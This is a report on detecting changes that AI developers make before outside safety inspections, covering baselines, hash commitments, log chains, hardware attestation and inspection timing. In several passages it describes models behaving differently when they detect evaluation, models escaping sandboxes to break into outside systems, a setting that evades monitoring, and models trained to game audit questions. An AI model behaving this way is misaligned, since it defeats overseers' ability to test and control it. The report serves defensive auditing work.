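# Detecting Changes Made to AI Evaluation Sites and Facilities Before an Inspection

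## What a developer can change before an inspection

Companies that build large AI models have begun to let outsiders check their safety work. An outside team may test a model before its release, read internal records, interview staff, or spend weeks in the developer's offices looking at live systems. So far most of these checks have rested on an agreement between the two sides, so the developer has known about them beforehand. Before the team arrives, the developer can delete, swap, rebuild or adjust what the team is coming to see, for good or bad reasons.

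An auditor in that position needs to know whether the system on the screen was already running before the developer knew about the inspection. The screen alone cannot show this, so the auditor needs an earlier record or traces that a change left behind.

An *auditor*, in the broad sense, is any outside person or body that checks a developer's claims, including evaluators, inspectors and regulators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more strictly, for rigorous verification based on deep access to non-public information, and notes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. An *evaluation environment* is the software in which someone tests a model. It consists of the sandbox (a sealed-off space meant to keep the model away from other computers), the tools and tasks given to the model, the scoring code, the network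 rules and the monitoring. An *audited facility* is a physical place under inspection, such as an office, laboratory or data centre.

The *notice period* runs from when the developer learns of an inspection until the auditor has working access. If an auditor arrives on site but waits three days for a laptop and a password, those days are part of the notice period, and the developer's engineers can still make changes during them.

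### Four kinds of alteration

A *pre-inspection alteration* is a change that someone makes because they expect an inspection and that makes the site look different from how it normally runs. The four kinds are removal, substitution, reconstruction and reconfiguration.

*Removal* takes something away and puts nothing in its place. For example, a developer's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) might spend a month finding ways around a network restriction, and an engineer might delete that month's transcripts before the auditor arrives. But missing logs don't prove concealment, because logs often disappear without anyone wishing to hide them. Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue told Help Net Security, in *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), that logs start to roll over as soon as an incident happens. She said that on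 numerous occasions a client had come back three days after she requested logs to say it could not find them or had never stored them. She was describing companies whose employees use AI tools without permission, but AI developers' logs also expire.

Some records never exist. Under zero data retention, an AI model provider does not store prompts and outputs, with exceptions that vary by provider. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the US Attorney General named this arrangement in a memorandum of 3 December 2026. The memorandum directs federal prosecutors to ask whether a company's records permit a reliable account of what people instructed and what the AI system did, but it creates no new duty to keep records. An auditor sees the same gap whether a log was never written or was recently deleted. A written retention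 policy helps to distinguish the two if it predates the notice period and if the deletion removed every record of a given age, not only the damaging ones.

*Substitution* replaces the original with something else and passes it off as the original. In the simplest AI case, the developer sends the auditor's questions to a more cautious version of the model than the one staff or customers use. A different model can also be used for innocent reasons. Developers update their models constantly, so a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) may replace the old one between the signing of the agreement and the first day of testing. Evaluators also sometimes work with a special variant, such as one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, but this isn't deceptive because the auditor knows which model is answering.

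In *reconstruction*, the developer makes a new version of something for the auditor to look at. It might build a fresh sandbox with the same name and tasks as the one its researchers use, but without the gaps that had built up in the old one. It might also write a new risk assessment and date it to last spring. Some copies are legitimate, as when a developer reproduces its internal systems for a remote evaluator to avoid exposing the real ones over the internet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator may find it hard to verify that such a copy matches the systems inside the company, and that the live systems change so often that keeping the copy up to date is prone to error. An honest copy can therefore be inaccurate because it is a month out of date.

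Reconstruction overlaps with substitution, since a copy shown in place of the original is also a swap. The practical difference is that a rebuilt environment is new, so accounts, files and error messages that should go back a year may all be only days old.

*Reconfiguration* changes settings without moving or removing anything. A developer that normally monitors a small sample of its agents' activity could monitor all of it for the week of the visit, then switch back. This is probably the easiest kind of change to make. Even one small setting can be decisive. Charnock and colleagues recount that, in the pilot assessment that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, carried out at Anthropic in March 2026, changing one environment variable (a named value that programs read when they run) was enough to mislabel agent traffic and make monitoring of it much less likely. METR reported this as a vulnerability,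 not as tampering.

Routine security patches also change a system's configuration, and a developer may install a newly released one the day before an auditor arrives. Settings can also be wrong from the start. Charnock and colleagues cite three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests reached the internet through misconfigured evaluation environments and broke into the systems of three organisations. An auditor who compared a description of a sealed environment with the real one would have found a mismatch, though no one had altered anything for an inspection.

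Staff behavior is harder to place in this scheme. Charnock and colleagues warn that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate documents or influence how staff behave. Curating documents is removal by selection, but coaching an engineer on what to say changes nothing on the site. The site also stays the same when employees decide on their own to keep quiet or to move a sensitive discussion to a channel that the evaluators cannot read. Comparing files will not reveal this behavior, so an auditor has to look for it in interviews.

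### Alteration and ordinary change

A change counts as an alteration only if it is made because of the inspection and has an effect that matters to an auditor. Many changes meet only one of these conditions. A routine patch changes how the site runs, but the inspection is not the reason for it. If staff tidy the cables because inspectors are coming, the effect is too minor to matter to an auditor.

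A lasting repair is a more awkward case. Suppose a developer hears of an inspection, reviews its monitoring and permanently closes a gap it finds. This is a good result if the auditor wants to know whether the system is sound today, and Charnock and colleagues argue in favour of spot checks that they could encourage developers to keep up good practices all year. But the repair also removes some of the evidence the auditor would need to establish how the monitoring worked during an earlier incident. The developer can avoid this problem by telling the auditor about the repair and keeping a copy of the old version. If the developer doesn't disclose the repair, the auditor will find it hard to distinguish an honest repair from a dishonest one.

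Auditors also have to sort through many ordinary changes. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the models and the software around them. Even an honest developer will therefore have changed a good deal over a two-week notice period. A difference between an earlier record and the present state gives an auditor reason to ask questions, but taken alone it is weak evidence of concealment.

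### When the model behaves differently by itself

A model can also mislead an auditor even if the developer does nothing. Models sometimes answer differently when they pick up on who is asking or on signs that they are being tested. Researchers call recognizing a test *evaluation awareness*.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment, reported by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce in August 2026, that kept the tasks the same but varied who the model appeared to be talking to. When that person appeared to work at an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer ones.

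Training can strengthen the tendency. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, in which the rate at which the model explicitly remarked on being in an evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who thinks evaluators are losing the ability to test models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

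Auditors need different checks for evaluation awareness and developer concealment. Swapping the model changes the files, so a digital fingerprint taken earlier can expose the swap. If the model has recognised a test, the files, settings and logs still match the developer's description, and the developer may be as unaware of the problem as the auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting that they are looking. Steinhardt doubts that sampling random interactions is enough, because it does not let anyone anticipate problems.

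Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could tag evaluators' traffic so that a test attack does not set off real alarms. This is sensible, but the tag could also allow a system to treat the auditor differently from other users. That would be reconfiguration if the developer wrote a rule to do it, and evaluation awareness if the model merely detected the tag and behaved more cautiously. The two would look much alike to the auditor.

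### Who inspects AI developers in late 2026

The most common arrangement is still access to a model shortly before its release, usually through an API, a connection that lets the evaluator send questions and receive answers without seeing the system behind it. The developer sets the schedule, so it has as much time as it wants beforehand, while the evaluator gets little notice. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. An independent evaluation often needs 20 or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

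In a newer arrangement, the *embedded assessment*, outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. METR's pilot at Anthropic was the first, and METR and Redwood Research followed it with an investigation at OpenAI in the summer. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. NDTV reports in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that six METR employees have company hardware and office space but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

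These arrangements are voluntary. So is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Legal duties are only starting to appear. Charnock and colleagues list three:

- The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models.
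- Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its requirements.
- California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is a duty to report, and brings no inspector to the door.

The Illinois text appears to mandate an audit, although NPR reported that no law mandates third-party evaluation. The company itself hires the auditor.

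These checks can't be relied on to catch a developer determined to deceive. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

### The record so far

A short search of news reports up to early December 2026 found no documented case of an AI developer altering a site before an inspection. The search did not cover court disputes over deleted data or disputes over which version of a model a company submitted to a public benchmark, so it may have missed a case there. Inspections of AI developers are also so rare that the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such changes don't happen. Any account of how to detect them therefore relies on a few pilots,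 audit theory, and the experience of industries that have been inspected for decades.

The nearest case involves a buyer of AI hardware. In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against three people for allegedly conspiring to divert servers containing export-controlled chips to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China, and that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. The manufacturer's auditors visited in August 2025, and some of the same replicas were allegedly used again for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce.

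One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Another, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

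In the terms used above, this would be substitution. Prosecutors say that Sun and a broker unboxed the replicas before the government's visit, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. An inspector who only counted boxes and read serial numbers could have missed the substitution. Switching on a single machine would have exposed it, and so would footage from the warehouse's surveillance cameras, which recorded the two men at work.

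## Recording what a site looked like before the inspection

A *baseline* is a trusted record of a site's state at an earlier date, which an auditor compares with the state found later. Without one, an auditor can rarely prove that something changed, because a setting looks the same whether it is a year old or a week old. Leftover traces sometimes show whether something changed, but they are incomplete, and the auditor often depends on the developer's staff to explain them.

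The developer's ordinary records may not be much help in establishing a baseline. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that after an error, organisations often cannot reconstruct which version of a model was live or who approved its release. The information sits in experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads. An honest developer could not clear itself of suspicion with records like these, so it also has a reason to want a baseline.

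### What to record

For an evaluation environment, eight components cover most of what a developer might alter.

| Component | What it is | A change that a baseline could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learned in training | A more cautious model in place of the usual one |
| System prompt | Standing instructions the model receives before any user's message | A new instruction to refuse more requests |
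| Container image | The packaged software from which the sandbox starts | A rebuilt sandbox without the old gaps |
| Task set | The problems given to the model | Missing tasks on which the model did something alarming |
| Scoring code | The program that turns the model's output into a result | A narrower definition of a successful attack |
| Network rules | The addresses the sandbox can reach | A recently closed route to the internet |
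| Monitoring settings | Which activity the monitor reads, and how much of it | Full coverage for the week of the visit |
| Access permissions | Who can read or change everything else | A deleted account that could edit logs |

Permissions and monitoring settings are often stored in a database or a cloud provider's control panel rather than in files, so someone has to export them before they can be recorded. The auditor should run the export or watch it. Settings that a program reads when it starts are easy to miss. For example, METR found an environment variable at Anthropic that could mislabel agent traffic. Engineers often supply this kind of setting at launch, in which case a fingerprint of the container image would not cover it.

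Ojewale and colleagues would also record who approved each change and why. An auditor who later finds a difference would then know whom to ask.

### Lodging a fingerprint

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

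A *hash commitment* uses this to fix a file's contents without handing the file over:

1. The developer freezes a copy of each component, and the auditor computes its hash or watches the developer do so.
2. They write the hashes into a list, the manifest, with each component's name, version and location.
3. The auditor takes the manifest away. The developer keeps the files.
4. At the inspection, the auditor hashes the files again and compares.

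The weights never leave the building, which makes this a modest thing to ask of a developer.

Cryptographers ask for slightly more than a plain hash. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment as com = Commit(*m*; *ρ*), where *m* is the file and *ρ* is a random string. The commitment must be *binding*, so that nobody can later open it to a different file, and *hiding*, so that it reveals nothing about the file. A plain hash does not hide a short file. If the file holds only a monitoring percentage, anyone can hash every whole number from 0 to 100 to find the match. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this, provided the developer keeps the string.

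Hashes also change when the differences don't matter. Rebuilding the same container may insert a new date, and saving a settings file in another editor may change its line endings. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses a similar problem in grant applications by recording two hashes, one of the original file and one of a standardised version without the invisible content. An auditor could do this with settings files. If only the hash of the original has changed, the difference is probably formatting.

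The same technique can create a fixed record of a plan as well as a file. For example, a developer could record the list of model versions it intends to search through before picking one.

### Chaining the entries of a log

Two snapshots don't show what changed between them. A developer could switch off half its monitoring in April and restore it in June, and the snapshots' fingerprints would still match. So the auditor also needs a running log of changes that nobody can edit without detection.

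*AuditWeave* (2026), a design for such logs, links the entries in a *hash chain*. Each entry's hash covers its position, its content and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*i*, *content*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. An auditor who recomputes the hashes can find the mismatch. To hide the edit, whoever made it has to recompute every later entry.

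*BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges that anyone who controls both its log and the checking software can easily rewrite the log from a chosen point and recompute the rest. They can also cut off the end, because the first 900 entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain.

The remedy is to send the latest hash and the number of entries to a second party, for example to the auditor every week. If entry 1,204 had a certain hash in April, the log shown in June must have the same hash for that entry. The developer can then rewrite undetected only the entries it has made since the last weekly message. Weekly messages are probably frequent enough for a two-week notice period, though a developer that hears of an inspection on day six of the week can still rewrite the previous five days of entries.

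These methods are old. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies them to AI agents, traces them from Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps to Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs that works at internet scale. But many earlier designs assume an honest operator and a dishonest outsider. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's CloudTrail service protects its logs with digests but still requires trust in Amazon as the operator, which fails once the operator is a party to the dispute. The same problem arises when a developer keeps the only log of its own conduct.

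### A timestamp from a third party

The auditor may also need to convince others that it did not invent the March manifest in June. A timestamping service can help. The developer or auditor sends the service only a hash of the manifest, and the service adds the time, signs the two together and sends them back. The usual standard is RFC 3161, which *NovaFabric* also uses.

A genuine timestamp prevents backdating, because a risk assessment written in June cannot carry one from March. However, it proves only that the file existed by that date, and the file could be years older. A developer could also timestamp five versions of a file on the same day and later produce whichever one suits it. To prevent that, the auditor should hold a single manifest with one hash per component.

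### Attestation by secure hardware

The methods described so far depend on the developer presenting the right file. *Attestation* relies less on the developer because the hardware produces a signed statement of which software it is running. The hardware contains a secure enclave, memory that the processor encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read it.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signatures. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip signs a statement containing the hashes. Bicakci lists three checks for the recipient: the signature must lead back to the manufacturer, the hashes must match a trusted list, and the statement must include a fresh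 number that the recipient supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. A manifest from March could provide part of the trusted list.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for AI audits. The developer sends its encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the tests and signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, code and questions to the result. The statement goes into a public log. A later user can then check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

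The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves without a GPU (the type of chip that normally runs large models), using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model compressed to 4 bits per weight. The team ran 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks:

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
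| Ordinary processor, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues say the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU. But by their own prices, that is the ratio for the ordinary processor, and the enclave costs about 48 times as much. They expected enclaves with GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as 5 times.

GPU enclaves now have much lower overhead than that. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, in an enclave on an Nvidia H100, using unpublished prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. They give the overhead as under 5%, but this is Nvidia's figure and they did not measure it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that total output per second fell by about 15% and 17%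 for two open models on the same type of cloud machine. For Nvidia's newer B200 chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), by the vendor Confidential.ai, reports a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. An auditor could accept any of these losses. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review.

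The Gemini test gives an auditor weaker evidence than the design was meant to provide. The evaluators could not inspect all of the code, because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, since each build uses private signing keys as an input. An enclave's security depends on the cloud operator and the chip maker not colluding. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report, so an auditor who suspected Google would have had to trust it for part of the evidence. That may be acceptable for keeping test prompts secret, which was the aim, but it is poorly suited to detecting concealment by the developer. Brundage and colleagues placed hardware attestation in their highest assurance level, and a test on one GPU is little progress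 toward that level.

Attestation also has limits that better engineering won't remove. It covers only the machine that issues it, and the developer may be running its agents on many others. It records the software at load time, so if the enclave allows remote login, an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed the attestation. Researchers have also broken some enclaves, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing AI chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

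### A manifest from March, checked in June

In an invented case, an auditor and a developer record the eight components and timestamp the manifest on 10 March. The developer also starts a log of changes and sends the auditor the log's latest hash and entry count every week. On 1 June the developer learns of an inspection, and on 15 June the auditor gets working access.

Seven fingerprints match, but the scoring code's does not. Its hash begins with 4be0 in the manifest, and the file on the server now gives 93af.

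This proves that the June file differs from the March file, so someone changed or replaced it during those fourteen weeks. The mismatch doesn't show who did it, exactly when, or why. It also doesn't show whether the change affects any result, or whether the developer ever used the March version to score anything.

So the auditor asks for the March file. The developer can't make one up now, because its hash must match the one in the manifest. Suppose the developer produces the right file, and it shows that the old code counted an attack as successful if the model broke into the target system, while the new code also requires the model to copy a file out. The auditor runs both versions on the same 200 saved transcripts and gets 46 successes with the old code and 17 with the new. If the two versions had differed only in a comment and given identical scores, the auditor could have dropped the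 matter.

The auditor next checks the date of the change. If the log has an entry for it on 22 April, and the hash that the auditor received on 24 April covers that entry, the change came more than five weeks before the notice. It may still have been a bad decision, but this inspection was not the reason for it. If the entry first appears under the hash sent on 5 June, the change could fall inside the notice period, and the auditor has good grounds for asking who requested it, though an engineer might have a decent answer. If the log has no entry for the change, it is incomplete, and the auditor should trust its other entries less.

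The developer might also say that it has lost the March file. The auditor can then report that the code changed and that the developer failed to keep a file it had agreed to keep, but cannot say what the change did.

### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

The seven matches deserve some suspicion too, because a commitment shows that a file is unchanged but not that it was the file in use. A developer could keep the March files untouched in a folder, show them to the auditor and run something else. Hashing files on the running machines helps, and attestation helps more where it is available.

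The manifest may also be incomplete. If it leaves out a second scoring script, nobody will check that script. Nuclear inspectors worry about similar gaps in the plant designs that states declare to them, so they also inspect the building.

A hash chain can't show whether a log entry was true when it was written. If an engineer writes "monitoring at 100%" when the real figure is 10%, the chain will preserve the false entry. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version of this problem in services that fine-tune models for customers, where the provider itself computes the hashes that customers rely on. It proposes tying these hashes to the customer's own data and to a hash of the original model, which the provider must publish before any contract begins.

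The developer can also stage the baseline. It knew about the 10 March visit and could have altered the site beforehand, so that the auditor recorded the altered site as the baseline. However, keeping up the deception from March to June is harder than keeping it up for a week, especially if the log has to account for every change.

Audit results can be misleading if the developer saw the test questions before committing to a model, even if the commitment is honest and the model never changes afterwards. Luck and colleagues showed this by designing training data around a known test. Their model scored over 99% on the audit questions and under 30% on new questions of the same kind. The cryptography still worked, because the audited model was the deployed one. Six of the nine published audit schemes they examined were at least partly open to such attacks. An auditor should therefore get the commitment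 to the model before the developer sees the test questions, and should use new questions each time.

### Random checks and outside records

An auditor can make false records riskier by choosing at random which records to check, after the developer has committed to all of them. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for verifying AI training, the provider finishes training and posts its commitments before a random draw selects which stretches to examine. *IMMACULATE* (2026) applies the idea to a running service. The provider publishes a hash of its model and sends a commitment to the model's internal calculations with every answer. The auditor asks questions like any other user, then reveals who it is and demands proof for those answers.

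With eight files there is no need to sample, since hashing all of them is cheap. Sampling matters when each check takes real work, such as comparing a saved transcript with other evidence. Suppose a developer has committed to 1,000 transcripts and 20 are false. If the auditor picks 100 at random and can recognise a false one on inspection, the chance of missing all 20 is

C(980, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 12%

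Random checks are good at catching widespread falsification, but if only one transcript is false, they have a 90% chance of missing it. They also can't find transcripts that the developer never listed. To find those, Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which tracks how a company used its computing power and may reveal work that no log covers.

A log is stronger evidence if the developer does not write it. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider's records may serve, as long as the two companies are independent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that all sides have vetted, such as taps that copy the traffic between AI chips and meters that measure their power use. An auditor could compare these records with the work the developer declared. Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues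 expect that cheats could get around it until substantial further research is done. A developer could already send an outsider a hash and entry count of its own log every week, since this needs no new hardware.

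## Choosing how much notice to give

A baseline is useful only when an auditor compares it with the site, and a developer that knows the date of the visit can prepare for it. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, considered different ways to time visits and concluded that auditors should ideally be on site permanently. They argue that AI developers change their systems too quickly for occasional visits, and that surprise visits take a lot of resources to arrange and sometimes add little. There have been too few AI inspections to test these claims directly, but research on similar questions in hospitals, nursing homes and pollution control helps to show when notice matters.

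### Four ways to time a visit

A *scheduled* inspection happens on a date both sides know, either once or at regular intervals, such as every three months. It is easy to staff, and an auditor who repeats the same tests each time can see whether the developer has fixed earlier faults. It works well for checking anything that takes longer to change than the notice period, but badly for checking a setting that an engineer can switch for the week of the visit. A developer can also agree to a one-off visit when it expects a good result and put it off when it doesn't. METR's pilot at Anthropic was a one-off, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up.

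An *event-triggered* inspection follows an event that both sides agreed in advance would justify one. Charnock and colleagues suggest as triggers a large jump in a model's capabilities, new tools or permissions for AI agents, a change to the monitoring, a serious incident, or evidence that a safety control has failed. Auditors are scarce, so it makes sense to send them where the risk has changed. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI also came after an incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

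Most events that trigger an inspection are visible only inside the company, so the developer finds out first, decides whether the event counts, and then tells the auditor. Suppose the developer notices an incident on 1 May and reports it on 8 May, and the auditor arrives on 15 May. The developer could have expected a visit for two weeks, but the auditor has known about the incident for only one. The auditor should ask when anyone at the company first noticed the event, and count the notice period from that date.

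An *unannounced* inspection takes place on a date that the developer doesn't know, though it may know that one can occur. In the version that Charnock and colleagues describe, the two sides agree on a period and the visit falls at random within it. The auditor then has a better chance of seeing the monitoring, the sandbox and the staff as they are on an ordinary day, and can test whether the conclusions of the last scheduled visit still hold. If the agreed period is only a fortnight, the developer can stage compliance throughout it, but staging compliance for a whole year is not very different from following the rules.

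*Continuous* inspection keeps auditors at the developer for months or years. Charnock and colleagues point to American precedents: the nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, the banking regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with assets above $500 billion, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present. The developer has no notice period in the usual sense, because there is no arrival to prepare for. But it always knows that outsiders may be looking, so anyone with something to hide will probably move it to a system or chat channel that the auditors can't see.

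These designs can also work together. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that nuclear arms control has used regular inspections, challenge inspections of suspect sites and permanent monitoring at facility gates.

### The odds over repeated visits

Suppose a violation is visible on a share *f* of days, for example because engineers switch off a monitor whenever it slows down a large job. The auditor visits on *k* days chosen at random and always recognises the violation if it is there. The chance of catching it at least once is

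1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If the violation is visible on one day in five and the auditor makes ten visits, the chance that at least one visit falls on a day when it is visible is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The inputs to this and the following calculations are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI developers.

| Share of days on which the violation is visible | 3 visits | 10 visits | 30 visits |
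|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Random visits, like random checks of transcripts, reveal habits but tend to miss rare events. An auditor looking into something that happened on two or three days last year should search for records of it rather than make more visits.

The formula also shows why a known date is so damaging. The chance of detection depends on the share of visit days on which the violation is visible. A developer that knows the dates can reduce this share to zero, and ten visits are then no more likely to reveal the violation than one.

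A visit can also fail when the violation is there, because someone has cleaned up first. Say that a single visit detects an ongoing violation with probability 0.9 before a clean-up and 0.3 after it. Over three visits, the chance of detection is

- without a clean-up, 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%
- with a clean-up before each visit, 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Getting back to 99.9% would take 20 visits. Preventing one clean-up may therefore help an auditor more than adding several visits.

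Both effects can occur together. Suppose a violation is visible on one day in five, and a visit on such a day detects it with probability 0.9. Ten random visits then catch it 86% of the time. If the auditor spends the first afternoon of each visit waiting in reception while someone cleans up the site, and the probability drops to 0.3, ten visits catch it only 46% of the time.

These figures depend on the visits being independent, meaning that missing the violation once doesn't make the auditor more likely to miss it again. That is often untrue. If the developer deletes the same log before every visit and the auditor always looks in the same place, three visits may have the same 30% chance of finding the violation as one. Auditors can reduce this problem by sending different people, examining different systems and using different methods.

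### When both sides choose their timing

The analysis so far has treated the developer's behaviour as fixed, but a developer can adapt to the auditor's habits. Game theorists model this as an *inspection game*, in which one side chooses when to inspect, the other chooses when to break the rule, and each tries to anticipate the other. If the auditor always comes on Mondays, the developer will break the rule on Tuesdays, until the auditor starts coming on Tuesdays instead. Either side can exploit a fixed pattern in the other's behaviour, so both do best by being unpredictable.

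A simple version shows how often the auditor needs to come. Each day, breaking the rule is worth *b* to the developer if nobody notices and costs it *p* if the auditor does. The auditor visits with probability *q* and detects a violation with probability *d*. On average the developer gains from a violation as long as

(1 − *qd*) × *b* > *qd* × *p*

so it stops being worthwhile once *q* reaches *b* / (*d*(*b* + *p*)).

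| Cost of being caught | Visits needed if *d* = 0.9 | Visits needed if *d* = 0.3, after a clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times the daily gain | 11% of days | 33% of days |
| Equal to the daily gain | 56% of days | No number of visits is enough |

The last entry is the most troubling for AI audits. If the developer can clean up before each visit and loses little when caught, even daily visits would not deter it. Under the present voluntary arrangements, the main penalty for being caught is probably a bad public report, so an auditor has reason to insist on publishing its findings before negotiating dates. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly, and would let the developer redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing.

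The model is crude because it treats each day separately, although a violation that lasts for months leaves traces that inspectors could find on a later visit. It also assumes that the developer weighs the risks and benefits of a violation, when many violations come from carelessness.

Violations never quite disappear. Visits cost money, so an auditor who felt sure of finding nothing would stop making them, and the developer would then have a reason to break the rule again. An auditor can avoid this by publicly committing to a certain rate of visits and keeping to it even after a long run of clean results.

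If an auditor promises one surprise visit per quarter and comes on 10 January, the developer knows that it is safe until April. Drawing lots every week avoids this, because a visit one week doesn't change the chance of a visit the next. With a chance of 1 in 13 each week, the auditor makes four visits a year on average. But luck can leave long gaps, and there is about a 12% chance of no visit in a given half-year. An occasional scheduled visit would limit these gaps.

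### Unannounced but predictable: nursing homes

Inspectors visit American nursing homes without warning, but they come about once a year, so managers can guess roughly when to expect them. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that homes reduced their effort after an inspection, when another one was unlikely, and increased it as the next one approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern. The measure of effort combines staffing levels with the choice of staff, as Decker explains in *Improving Nursing Homes in America*.

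Gandhi and colleagues then modelled the effects of less predictable timing. They estimated that it would raise effort as much as 10% more inspections would, with little loss of information about the homes. *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2026), from LTCCC, an advocacy group for people in long-term care, puts the benefit at about 92 lives a year. Decker reports somewhat higher figures from the same research (12% and 104 lives), so the estimates may have changed between versions. All of these figures come from the model, not from a trial in which inspectors randomised their visits.

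An AI auditor can apply this lesson without extra staff by keeping the same number of visits but making their dates harder to guess.

### A published calendar: air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows many sites to measure particle pollution only every sixth day, to save money. It publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to check the air quality on the other five days.

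Pollution near 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013 averaged 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days, which is about the difference between a weekday and a weekend. The gap exceeded 7% in counties where the previous month's pollution had been above the level of the annual legal limit, and there was almost no gap where the air had recently been clean.

Several checks support the view that people were responding to the calendar. After 490 of the monitors shut down, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the days they had monitored. Zou found no gap around more than 800 sites that measured pollutants with no legal limit, mostly on the same calendar, or around sites that measured every day.

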